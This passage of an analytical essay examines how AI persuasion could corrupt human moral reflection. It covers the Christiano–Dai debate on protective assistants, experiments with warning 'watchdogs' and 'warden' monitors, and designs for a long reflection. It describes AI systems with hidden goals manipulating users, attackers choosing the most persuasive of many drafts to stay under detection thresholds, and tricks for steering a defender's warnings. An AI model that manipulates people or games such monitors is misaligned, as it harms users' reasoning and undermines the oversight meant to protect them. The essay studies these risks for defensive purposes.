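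Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (2026) argues that what spreads is the underlying pattern of ideas, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could be sincerely kind while the pattern that produced it harmed its users as it spread. Douglas also borrows the biological principle that how much harm a parasite does depends on how it spreads. A persona that depends on a long private relationship needs a user who is well enough to keep returning. One that spreads through online posts needs the user only until the posts are up. Text that spreads by getting into the training data of future models doesn't need the user to stay well at all.

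If this is right, distinct variants suited to different routes should have appeared by late 2026. Douglas says that continued uniformity would be evidence against strong selection. Testing the prediction would require systematic counts, which Lopez's search didn't provide. Douglas also notes that companies can retrain or withdraw the models that produce these patterns, whereas nobody has that kind of control over the hosts of ordinary parasites.

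There is even less evidence that chatbot users in general are coming to share the same opinions. Lopez observed that people with very different interests ended up posting constantly about spirals, but those people had stood out because they posted about spirals. In the DeliberationBench experiment, participants' political opinions didn't become more alike after talking to a chatbot, but ten-minute conversations are too short to show what years of using the same few models would do.

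### Whether people would snap out of it

Even widespread memetic capture would be only a setback if people eventually recovered. Paul Christiano and Dai disagree about whether they would, and this is the main reason their estimates of the value lost to bad deliberation differ so much. Christiano estimated that 10% would be lost to avoidable failures and 10% to harder ones, while Dai estimated a total loss of well over half. Christiano thought competition might prevent half of the avoidable losses but few of the harder ones.

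How widely a bad idea spreads depends heavily on how often people give it up. Suppose that each year 1% of the people who don't hold the idea adopt it, and 2% of those who hold it give it up. In the long run, a third of the population will hold it (0.01/0.03). If only 0.1% of believers give it up each year, the share rises to about 91% (0.01/0.011).

Once people lock in their views, they can no longer recover from a self-spreading idea. If 2% of believers recover each year and nobody new adopts the idea, 82% of the original believers will still hold it after ten years and 13% after a century. So if believers could make their views permanent after ten years, most would do so before they had recovered.

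Christiano assumed that most people will keep recovering as long as they are free to change their minds. He thought the avoidable losses would come mainly from people's ability to lock in a poor view, and he was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. Where societies have regressed, violence and insecure property often seem to have played an essential part, and he was imagining a future where people are safe and prosperous.

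Dai fears that safety and prosperity would remove the pressure that makes people recover. In his view, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Without that pressure, the standards could drift. People choose beliefs partly to signal something about themselves, so ways of reasoning can change as fashions in clothes do. New media can also disrupt them without anyone intending it. Dai had watched people close to him become certain that the 2020 American election had been stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it. He conceded that this isn't direct evidence of permanent decline, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future.

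Christiano himself raised an example that might help Dai's case. Communist China may have changed course only because its policies had failed to solve basic material problems. If AI had kept everyone fed anyway, those policies might have lasted much longer.

The evidence on recovery comes mostly from factual errors. Lopez reports that users of the spiral personas most often recovered when the AI told them too blatant a lie. Participants whom Costello and colleagues had misled about conspiracy theories also recovered quickly once an AI system corrected them. These cases support Christiano's assumption, but a moral mistake may never produce a blatant lie that anyone could notice, and the homeschoolers in the year 3000 would never hear the correction. His assumption seems reasonable for people who keep arguing with outsiders, but it is much less safe for people whose AI can keep every outsider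 away.

### Compared with failures of alignment

Barnes judged the threat from persuasion to be "maybe 10x smaller" than the threat from more standard alignment failures, in which AI systems seek power for their own goals. She still thought work on persuasion could be worthwhile if the problem proved fairly tractable. She also warned that the two threats overlap, since perhaps a quarter of the catastrophes that look like alignment failures would involve persuasion across a whole society.

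Christiano, by contrast, rated the value lost to bad deliberation as about as important as AI alignment, and guessed that people were investing ten to a hundred times less in it. Neither his judgment nor the previous one rests on a calculation, and they are compatible because his covers every way people might reason badly, including mistakes that nobody persuaded them to make.

Barnes suspected that her essay had focused too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before AI with goals of its own. She thought the bigger risks might come after people had solved alignment in a narrow sense but were still not "philosophically competent" enough to keep persuasion from damaging their reflection. The deferral period would begin in that situation. People would already have avoided the larger threat in her comparison, AI with its own goals, and persuasion would be one of the main dangers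 left.

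## Can a person's own AI protect them?

Ann has her own powerful AI, so the obvious defence against Ben's AI is to have hers check what reaches her. A protective assistant is a person's own AI used to screen, explain or answer attempts to influence them. Ann's could block Ben's messages, attach warnings to them or argue back. In recent experiments, even simple protective assistants protected people fairly well against pushy advice about hotels and investments. In 2021, Paul Christiano and Wei Dai argued about a harder case, in which someone needs protection while trying to work out what is right.

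### Recognising a trick and inventing one

Christiano imagined a future in which automated systems look at most messages before he does and tell him what effect the sender intends. He thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Suppose Ben's AI drafts many messages, predicts how Ann would react to each, and sends the one most likely to make her stop caring about animals for a bad reason. An equally good AI on Ann's side can make the same prediction and withhold the message, explain the problem to her, or allow for the effect later. The argument depends on capability parity, meaning that the defender's AI is as capable and as well informed as the attacker's.

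He made this more precise with a simple case. Let X be the judgment Ann would reach through idealised deliberation, and Y the judgment she actually reaches. Her AI can't observe X, so after seeing Y it acts on its best estimate of X, called E. Ben sends Ann a message to distort Y, hoping to change E.

If Ann's AI knows everything Ben knows, he can't push E in a direction he can predict, because her AI would predict the same push and allow for it. And if his message moves Y in a predictable direction, her AI knows that Y has become a poorer guide to X.

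For example, suppose Ann rates how much animals count from 0 to 100. Before she answers, her AI's best guess at X is 50, with a standard deviation of 20, and her answers usually differ from X by random errors with a standard deviation of 10. If she says 30 and everything is normally distributed, her AI should move its estimate four fifths of the way from 50 to 30, to 34. Now suppose Ben's message lowers people's answers by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Ann's AI adds the 10 back, treats her answer of 30 as 40, and moves its estimate only four ninths of the way from 50 to 40, to about 46.

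Ben's message doesn't change the estimate on average, across all the answers Ann might give. But it does some damage, because her AI now learns less from her about what she would think on reflection. That would be enough for Ben if he only wanted to keep her thinking from having any influence.

Christiano listed several complications. Nobody has defined the ideal deliberative process that X refers to. Treating Ann's opinion as evidence also differs from deferring to her. In the example, she says 30 and the AI acts on 46, so she would have to authorise this in advance, and Ben could try to persuade her to withdraw her permission. Other people's behaviour is evidence about X too, and Ben may know things about those people that Ann's AI doesn't.

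### The best of ten messages

Dai imagined an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Christiano in their name, perhaps for years, so that he comes to believe some moral theory and spreads it to his friends. Every message looks like part of a normal conversation about ethics. Christiano suggested a simple model of this, in which the attacker thinks of several things a person might plausibly say and always chooses the one that pushes hardest towards the theory.

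Suppose honest messages shift Ann's view by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Ben's AI drafts ten such messages at a time and sends the one that will shift her furthest in the direction Ben wants, so the messages she receives shift her by about 1.5 on average. One shift of that size is weak evidence of selection, since about one honest message in fifteen would shift her at least that far. But four of Ben's messages shift her by about 6 in total, while the total for four honest messages has a standard deviation of only 2. Honest messages would produce a total that high, three standard deviations above their average, only about once in a thousand tries. Ann's AI can use this record to discount Ben's fifth message before she reads it.

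This calculation assumes that honest messages would leave Ann where she started, but the arguments may favour Ben. If animals count for less than she thinks, and honest messages would therefore shift her by 1.5 on average, four of them would also shift her by about 6. The effects of selected messages would vary less than those of honest ones, but four messages are far too few to show this, and Ben's AI could hide the difference by sometimes sending its second-best draft.

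Christiano recognised that a defender can tell which of two messages pushes harder towards a conclusion, but doesn't see the drafts that the attacker threw away. The defender therefore can't tell whether the messages push surprisingly hard or whether good reasoning leads to that conclusion.

Ann's AI could try to fill the gap by writing ten sincere messages itself and predicting their average effect on her view. If it predicts no change, Ben's messages look selected. This works only if her AI knows what a sincere person in Ben's position would say. Christiano thought the problem arises only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know and Ann and her AI do not, or when she has chosen to rely on a process that involves other people. This narrows the problem, but moral reflection still largely meets these conditions because people rely on one another's experience. If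 Ben has spent twenty years working on a fish farm, Ann's AI may be unable to predict how an honest account of those years would affect her view.

Real AI systems also predict people's reactions much less accurately than the example assumes. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) collected 1,035 conversations between people and AI and tested whether language models could predict how far each person's belief would shift. The predictions correlated with the actual shifts at only about 0.3 to 0.5 and were systematically miscalibrated.

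Poor prediction makes an attack weaker but also harder to notice. If the predictions of Ben's AI correlate with Ann's reactions at 0.4, choosing the best of ten messages will shift her by about 0.6 each time, instead of 1.5 with perfect prediction. Her total shift then takes 25 messages to reach three standard deviations from chance, and by then she has moved by 15 instead of 6. More generally, if each message shifts her by *m*, the total reaches that threshold after 9/*m*² messages, when she has moved by 9/*m*. A weaker persuader can therefore move her further before anyone notices, if it sends enough messages and their effects add up, which nobody has yet established.

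*The Hidden Puppet Master* also found that spotting manipulative tactics in a conversation does little to predict how far the person's belief moved. An assistant that looks for flattery and false urgency may therefore warn Ann about messages that wouldn't have affected her. This supports Christiano's preference for judging messages by their effects, though nobody can yet predict those effects well.

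### Filters that expect people to stay the same

Dai asked Christiano for a sentence that his AI might say to him during such a conversation. Christiano answered that it depends on the attack. He said his AI should explain the possible error if a message would lead him to a false inference, and help him carry out his preferred policy on threats if the message contains one. But Dai was worried about a friendly discussion that ends in a false philosophical conclusion because of an error that neither the person nor the AI can find.

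Dai considered how an automatic filter would handle this. Ann's AI might model what each of her friends would naturally say, and treat anything unusual as a sign that someone else's AI had manipulated them. If an old friend who has always enjoyed fishing decides on reflection that it is wrong, the friend's own AI might warn that telling Ann would look suspicious to her AI and increase the risk of being blocked. The friend might then talk about something else. Such a filter would also have flagged someone who turned against slavery in a town full of slave owners. If everyone used these filters, moral progress would depend more on what the filters predicted people would think than on what people actually thought.

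A bad filter would also be hard to repair. People would need to work together on a better model of how sincere people change their minds, but anyone who offered to help might be trying to corrupt the model. Dai feared that this could make a poor early design permanent.

Christiano replied that he would look directly at what a message does to the listener and why that is bad, rather than judge whether the speaker had been compromised. But he accepted that his proposal would look a lot like Dai's when people are trying to answer a moral question together and some may be sabotaging the attempt. People would face this situation in the deferral period if they kept reflecting together, so Dai's objection seems to deserve more than the brief reply it got.

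### Arguing back

Ann's AI could let Ben's messages through and answer them. Another AI safety researcher suggested to Dai that an assistant could say that a letter looks one-sided and that there are good replies to it. It might also tell Ann that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wants to read this one.

Dai saw two problems. First, people can fall for bad counterarguments as easily as for bad arguments, so a capable AI will always know of some persuasive reply. The warning would therefore appear on every letter, even sound ones. Second, if Ann asks to see the reply, she exposes herself to another text that an AI chose for its power to convince her. Her friends might stop sending her their ideas for fear that her AI would persuade her of the opposite.

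Ann's AI might be able to make its warning more informative by estimating how easily it could convince her of each side if it tried equally hard. If it could convince her of either side, Ben's having convinced her is very little evidence about animals. If it could convince her of only one, that is at least weak evidence for that side. But her AI would have to become very good at predicting how to persuade her, and she would have to trust it not to use what it learned.

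Dai's correspondent put the chance that AI persuasion causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000, roughly a hundred times lower than for failures of intent alignment, but called the numbers behind this "very fake". One reason for the low estimate was that a catastrophe would require AI to be better at persuading people than at defending them, unless people chose not to defend themselves. Dai thought persuasion was as dangerous as intent alignment failures, or up to five times less so.

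An assistant could also rewrite messages. The system in *Proactive Defense* (2025) includes an AI agent that looks for fallacies in a text and another that rewrites the text to correct them while keeping all of its information. It draws on the idea that people resist persuasion better if they have already met a weakened form of it along with a rebuttal. Rewriting could work well for a news article with a misleading statistic. But if the conclusion of Ben's argument about fish depends on a word that changes meaning, nobody can correct the fallacy and keep the argument. Ann would also be reading her assistant's opinion of what Ben should have said. Showing her the original with the objection beside it would be safer.

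### Support from a theory of good reasoning

Dai proposes that AI should support and correct people's philosophical reasoning using a sound account of metaphilosophy, that is, of which ways of reasoning to trust. He has called this "metaphilosophical paternalism". It would close the gap in Christiano's argument, because Ann's AI could check whether Ben's messages rely on sound methods without knowing how much animals count. For instance, if people tend to misjudge the interests of creatures with unfamiliar faces, the AI might use the account to work out how far to correct for that.

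Dai wants an account even clearer than today's understanding of mathematics, whose foundations philosophers still dispute. He accepts that sceptics may be right that no such account exists, and that people may reject any account that undermines beliefs they cherish. He points out that if no such account exists, people might have no agreed way to tell whether an argument in ethics is any good, even with unlimited time and computing power. He would find that very strange, and would hope to learn at least why it was so.

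Dai also suggests that it might take a great deal of further computation to show that an account undermines a cherished belief, so people could accept the account before they knew which beliefs they would have to give up. That may be true, but they could easily change their minds once they found out. He adds that how to treat those who reject the account is itself a philosophical question, so a better understanding of philosophy might help to answer it.

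Nobody has an account like this, so no assistant can use one. But an AI can already apply the tests that nearly everyone accepts, such as checking whether a word changes meaning partway through an argument. Ann would mainly lack help with the moral premises that pass those tests.

### Deposits, reputation and closed ears

Christiano said filtering was the smaller part of the defence he imagined. He expected human attention to be so valuable that people would ignore messages from strangers, and he thought attackers would usually be unable to force information on anyone, just as they are usually unable to shoot people today. Anyone who wanted him to read something would normally have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. His AI could also report manipulation to systems that track people's reputations. Attackers would then face some penalty even if Christiano discovered the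 manipulation late, or discovered only a few of the attempts.

Suppose senders must each deposit £2,000 and lose it if the recipient's AI later shows that they were manipulative. If the AI catches 5% of manipulative messages, each one costs its sender £100 on average. That would deter most advertisers, but not someone who hopes to redirect Ann's share of the future. If the AI also wrongly accuses 1% of honest senders, an honest message costs £20 on average, which is a lot for someone who only wants to recommend an article about fish.

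Someone must also decide what counts as harm. Christiano would hold senders liable for what he would judge harmful on reflection. This works for a lie that Ann later discovers. But if Ben's AI has changed her values thoroughly enough, she won't judge the change harmful even on reflection, and she will return Ben's deposit.

People could also tell their AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and to rely on carefully chosen material for any new moral progress. Ann's AI could still learn from a stranger that a bridge had closed, but a stranger's essay wouldn't change its estimate of what she values. Much of her reflection with other people would stop, however. Christiano could accept this because he expected the dangerous phase to take little calendar time, and moral deliberation could wait until afterwards. He worried more that people would tell their AI not to protect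 them and keep arguing on the internet. He was less concerned about whether communities could later recover their trust in one another.

He expected people to vary in how careful they were, just as computers vary in how secure they are. Those who are easiest to manipulate would in some sense "drop out" of shaping the future for a while. He thought many would return later, for example through states that still cared about their welfare. He concluded that the problem wasn't especially hard in principle but might be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

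### Labels, warnings and training

Telling people that they are dealing with AI is the simplest protection, but it does little to make them harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some saw the message labeled as written by an expert AI, some saw it labeled as written by a human expert, and the rest saw no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds.

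*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same for live conversations. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to AI anyway.

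A third group also saw the chatbot's aim and its instructions, including the order to conceal the aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They thought of more counterarguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative. This fits Strudler's idea that some influence works only because the target doesn't know how it works. But the researchers gave participants an accurate description of the chatbot, whereas Ben has no wish to provide one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that the effect of such notices could weaken as people get used to them.

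A general warning may help people resist a chatbot's persuasion, even if they don't know which side it will argue. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were told that AI systems can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Such warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference. Trust in AI as a whole didn't fall significantly. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

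*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people also became harder for AI to persuade after an exercise in which they played a language model in training. Judging by how participants described themselves, this didn't seem to be only because they knew more about AI or trusted it less.

None of these results shows that people became better at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. A warning that halves the effect of everything an AI says will protect Ann from Ben's six considerations about animals, but it will also halve the effect of the other four if her own AI mentions them. Orchinik and Rand say future work should make people more discerning, not just more sceptical, and *Train Yourself as an LLM* makes the same recommendation. Discernment is most of what matters for moral reflection, because a person who stops listening to avoid being manipulated also misses the good arguments.

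### A watchdog and a warden

An assistant that follows the conversation can be more selective. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate AI detects manipulation. In the experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies were scripted to be manipulative, for example by flattering the user or by making one hotel sound wonderful and its rival dull.

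| Protection | How often people followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference, though with 30 people in each group the study could easily have missed smaller effects. Half of the unprotected participants chose a hotel that was both more expensive and worse rated than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. Yet 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warnings didn't make them noticeably more aware of manipulation afterwards. Avoiding a bad choice without noticing the manipulation is fine when booking a hotel, but less satisfactory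 for Ann, who wants to understand why an argument is bad as well as avoid acting on it.

In the group with dismissable warnings, the protective AI missed about 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations and gave about 4.1 alarms during the other 18 replies. Some of these may not have been real mistakes, since the chatbot didn't always follow its script. But if the rates are roughly right, about a third of the alarms were false, even though more than a third of the chatbot's replies were manipulative. At the same rates, about 93% of the alarms would be false if only one message in fifty were manipulative. People would probably start ignoring the alarms, or avoiding anyone the AI warned them about.

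In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", an assistant that sends the user private advice. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with the help of an AI, such as whom to hire or where to invest, and in two of the four the AI had a hidden goal. The AI achieved this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden was an ordinary language model with a short set of instructions, and it was older and weaker than the model with the hidden goal.

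When the AI was honest, the warden reduced the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. It did worst in the hiring task, where it often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In one false alarm, it accused an honest adviser of "introducing new doubts about your chosen candidate" to change the user's mind. In moral reflection, someone who raises new doubts about a view Ann has just adopted may be doing her a great service. A warden that treated this as an attack would protect whatever opinion she held, including one that Ben had given her.

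Without known answers about whether fish matter, the designers of a moral warden couldn't even count its false alarms.

### When the attacker has the better AI

Wachowiak and colleagues also tested wardens less capable than the manipulator, using AI systems in place of human targets. Across 14 scenarios, the manipulator succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the target, 12.8% with a mid-level warden and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. Even the weakest warden therefore provided most of the protection. This is encouraging, but the simulated targets followed a warden's advice much more closely than people did. The manipulator's standard instructions also didn't mention the warden, so they gave it no obvious reason to hide its tactics.

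Much of the manipulation the wardens caught was crude, such as guilt-tripping, peer pressure and requests for access to far more files than a task required. A weak AI can recognise guilt-tripping by a strong one, but it may be unable to see what is wrong with a carefully chosen argument about ethics. In the simulations, manipulators succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only say that there was a risk. If Ann's AI can't find the flaw in an argument, it can't give her that explanation.

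A stronger attacker could also use Ann's own assistant to mislead her. If Ben's AI can predict what triggers her assistant's warnings, it can avoid doing those things and provoke Clara's allies into doing them. Ann would then hear warnings mostly about people who disagree with Ben. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier research in which faulty monitoring systems steered users away from accurate content, so such an attack wouldn't require much ingenuity.

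Ann has one advantage that doesn't depend on how capable her AI is. Her AI can have far more information about her than Ben's does, because she can show it her diaries, her past changes of mind and her reactions to thousands of earlier arguments. Ben's AI has to infer these things unless he gets the same records. Christiano also had structural advantages for the defender in mind, though he admitted that they have to make up for the attacker's freedom to choose where to attack.

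If Ben's AI is still much better, Ann's can fall back on measures that don't require it to understand his arguments. It can limit how often he reaches her, make her wait before acting on anything he says, and keep his messages until a more capable system can examine them. But someone has to decide who can reach her and when.

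## What would a protected environment for moral reflection require?

If Ann's own AI can't tell whether Ben's arguments are sound, she could still change where, when and how she hears them. A protected environment is a setting whose rules, pace and channels of contact keep outside pressure from deciding the result of moral reflection. Philosophers have proposed something like this for all of humanity, lasting centuries or much longer, but they mostly left the design for later. Researchers have tried small, brief versions with volunteers, but they assumed that nobody was trying to manipulate the result. Another problem is that whatever keeps Ben out will also keep out much of what Ann needs to hear.

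### The long reflection and its critics

The best-known proposal is the long reflection, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a passage from Ord's book *The Precipice* in which humanity first secures its long-term potential and then takes its time to work out which future it really wants.

In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, with almost no risk of extinction and no attempt yet to settle other stars. They would lock in as little as possible and would not commit even to one method of moral philosophy. AI would supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, but people would judge what was right, or hand over those judgments only gradually. MacAskill thought that telling an AI to find out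 what's right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do".

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the plan is a mistake. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) quotes suggested lengths for the reflection, from centuries to millions of years. In excerpts reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that small local choices often add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. He says preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one needed to prevent nuclear war. He also argues that people would get used to a static world of debate and might come to think it ideal, and that if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

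In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested forbidding only changes that are irreversible in principle, not those that are merely hard to reverse. Someone replied that this rule would forbid very little, because almost nothing except extinction is irreversible if people devote enough resources to undoing it. Another reader doubted that anyone could maintain a thousand-year ban on treatments that extend life beyond 120 while humanity decided whether it wanted an ageless society. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker asks whether humanity could reach such a period of reflection, keep it going, or find the right answer by the end.

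Hanson's objection is strongest against a plan to stop the whole world from changing. It is weaker against a plan to protect only some people while they deliberate, along with the resources they have set aside, though the world will keep changing around them.

A longer reflection period also gives people more time to corrupt it. Paul Christiano guessed that each year of delay before spreading into space would lose about a billionth of the future's value, so even a million years would lose only about 0.1%. Corruption could lose far more. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone permanently captures the process, it has a 98% chance of surviving 25 years, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and about a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. On these numbers, the risk of corruption is a much better reason to keep the period short than the value lost through delay.

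Christiano himself imagines a more modest arrangement, in which a community of people live recognisable lives and change slowly. They would use technology to become less hungry, sick and quarrelsome, but would stay isolated from things they couldn't understand. He thinks the ability to make someone much smarter is no reason to do it quickly.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses "viatopia" for a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society might keep its options open, arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of a 2026 interview, he compares this to the American Constitutional Convention,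 which fixed a process for making decisions and left room to experiment.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, warns against relying too much on later reflection. If careful and modest thinkers end up in control of the future, they will probably have avoided most of the worst outcomes already. The greater danger is that events pass a point of no return before such people have any control. A protected environment therefore has to work even when some of the people around it are not careful or modest, because that is when it is most needed.

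### Who may speak, and how members can check what they hear

Someone has to control who may address the people who are deliberating. Otherwise an outsider could flood one member with messages, or tell each member a different story. One possible rule is that outsiders may submit any argument, but only to a shared archive that all members and critics can read. Outsiders could then no longer show each person only what would move that person, and others could answer everything they submitted.

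Under this rule, Ann would lose the private conversations in which people often change their moral views. The rule would also give a lot of power to whoever ran the archive. Wei Dai raised a similar concern about a proposal to let highly trained supervisors act as gatekeepers for AI systems. He thought such power could easily corrupt them, and that it would be hard to design training that reliably prevented this.

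Members also need to know where messages and evidence come from. Otherwise, Ben could pose as fifty different retired fish farmers and write to them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes software that would break a document into claims, trace each one to the original data, and detect sources that only cite one another. Another proposed tool would highlight loaded language, selective quotation and misdescribed sources.

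Checking everything this way would be expensive. In Forethought's example, a person reads 30 pages an hour, each with 20 sentences, and the software queries a language model five times per sentence. If each query uses 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of text models process), an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens. At late-2025 prices, that would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. Few people could afford this for everything they read, but a community could check its archive once for everybody.

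Tracing a claim to its source works well for the claim that fish avoid places where something has hurt them. It won't lead to data for the claim that pain matters less in a creature that won't remember it, though it might show who first made the claim and who paid them. Tracing could also deter useful witnesses. A fish farm worker may describe cruelty only if his employer can't identify him, so the community would need someone it trusted to confirm that he works there without publishing his name.

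### A human pace and no early commitments

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost much of its persuasive advantage when they slowed it down and shortened its messages. A community could do something similar by releasing no more material each week than its members can read and discuss.

Public deliberation can be very slow even without such limits. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how patients, doctors and others affected helped remake the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patients praised the new rules, but the process took 20 years, and everyone who needed a kidney in that time was subject to the old ones. If animals matter a great deal, they too will be harmed during every year that Ann's community spends thinking. The community would therefore need provisional rules, such as a ban on easily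 avoided practices that would be terrible if animals counted.

A slow pace won't help if Ann can sign away her share in one afternoon. Members also need a rule against giving an AI irrevocable instructions about animals before the period ends. This prevents Ben from making a temporary success permanent. But it also rules out some bargains that would benefit both sides, such as Ann permanently giving up fish farming in exchange for a permanent concession from Clara. The rule might exempt promises that keep options open, such as a promise never to seize another member's share.

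Hanson's point about small choices also applies here. Suppose the members raise their children in a town with no animals. Nobody has formally committed to anything, but after 20 years the community may find it very hard to care about animals that half its members have never met.

### Several advisers and several groups

If all members of a community consult one AI system, they will share its mistakes. Suppose an adviser misses 20% of the flaws in moral arguments. Three such advisers would all miss only 0.8% of flaws if their mistakes were unrelated. But if half of each adviser's misses come from a blind spot they share, all three will miss about 10% of flaws, and adding a fourth would barely help. The community should therefore choose, as far as it can, advisers built by different developers with different data and training methods. That may be difficult because developers train their models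 on much of the same text.

Members can test for some kinds of bias. Forethought suggests "flip tests", which swap the organisation or ideology attached to a position and check whether the AI's assessment changes. If an adviser rated an argument higher with Ben's name on it than with Clara's, members would know something was wrong. The test wouldn't reveal a mistake about fish that the adviser made no matter who was speaking.

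Several advisers could also put more pressure on members than one would. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) describes research in which groups of AI agents steered people's opinions towards consensus by increasing social pressure. To reduce this risk, each adviser could give its assessment before seeing the others', and members could read the disagreements before any summary.

Dividing a decision among separate groups of people offers another kind of protection. Suppose a manipulator has a 20% chance of capturing any one group. If the decision depends on a majority of five groups, and his attempts succeed or fail independently, his chance of winning falls to about 6%. It stays close to 20% if whatever works on one group works on all of them.

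The community can look for such influence by varying what the groups hear. Some could hear Ben's case first and Clara's a year later, and others the reverse. If every group ends up agreeing with whoever it heard first, members should put little trust in any group's conclusion.

MacAskill hoped that very well-informed people with plenty of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and said that he would become more doubtful that one exists if they didn't. But groups can converge because they share a weakness, such as finding it hard to sympathise with fish. Keeping groups apart can also slow them down, since one may spend years on an argument that another could have refuted in a day.

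### Corruption from inside

Members will bring their own faults. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists several human flaws, including the lack of a workable moral framework, poor judgment about one's own philosophical competence, and a tendency to treat morality as a status game. Isolation could make the last one worse, because members could seek approval only from one another. Ann might stop mentioning fish just because her friends found the subject tiresome.

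Secret votes and guaranteed time for minority views would help, as would a rule that nobody loses any of their share for disagreeing. These protections would also help cranks and any of Ben's allies inside the community, but the community can't deny them the protections without deciding in advance which dissenters are sincere.

Members must also be free to leave, or a manipulative leader could trap them. But if people can take their shares with them and commit those shares immediately, Ben only has to tempt members out one at a time. The community could let members leave at any time but keep the ban on irrevocable instructions on their shares until the period ends. Someone who left in the second year might reasonably object that the community was still controlling their property eight years later.

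The community can check for some kinds of corruption without knowing how much animals matter. Each year, organisers could add a few deliberately flawed arguments to the archive, some for each side, and count how many flaws members caught. If members caught 80% of the flaws in arguments they disliked and 30% in arguments they liked, their reasoning would be biased whichever side was right. But this would test only their logic, because a moral premise that everyone agreed was false wouldn't fool anyone. Members might also trust the archive less once they knew it contained planted errors.

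### Isolation against contact

Most of these rules limit contact with other people, but moral reflection also needs that contact. The writer Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique, but he quickly changed his mind after voluntarily undergoing it. He must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, so it's hard to say what fact he learned. Yet the experience seems to have taught him something that no description had.

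Dai suggested that AI systems could learn what to value from idealised people, who would do their thinking in a safe, familiar setting. Hitchens came up in a discussion of the objection that people in a real situation may judge it better than people who reason about it from somewhere safe. Dai replied that his idealised people could choose to undergo even waterboarding once they had worked out how to do it safely, and that, unlike real people, they wouldn't have to face strange new experiences before they were ready.

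Ann's community could follow the same principle by letting members visit fish farms when they felt ready. But experiences can mislead people as well as inform them. Without lying, Ben could take members to his cleanest farm and Clara could take them to the worst one she knew. The community could choose farms at random, but it would still have to decide whether a farm visit was the right kind of experience, since watching wild fish being eaten alive might lead members to a different conclusion.

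Too much isolation could also make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. That seems plausible, because people who only debate ethics can go for years without the regular evidence of their mistakes that they would get from building bridges or treating patients.

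Christiano suggested that rivals might deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, and meet again once they were ready. They could still interact in the meantime, but he thought they could not genuinely learn from each other. If Ann and Ben deliberated separately for ten years, Ben couldn't manipulate Ann, but she would lose the critic with the strongest reason to find her mistakes.

They may also have no good way to meet again. Ben might have spent those ten years thinking honestly about animals, or preparing one extremely persuasive speech. Either way, he would arrive with a carefully worked-out case, and Ann would have no record of his earlier messages to help her tell the difference. Ben would have the same doubts about her. Christiano thought that if either side had become hostile while they were apart, negotiating in good faith might be very hard until technology had more or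 less stopped advancing.

He mentioned two remedies he called exotic. Ann and Ben could share details of what they had done while apart, or each could join a new community built for the purpose, with origins the other trusted. Records of their time apart would help only if Ben couldn't edit them, so the two would have to agree on how to keep them before they separated. Ten years of records would also be far too much for Ann to read, so she would have to rely on an AI to tell her what they showed. If Ben knew Ann would see everything, he might avoid exploring ideas that could embarrass him, even in private.

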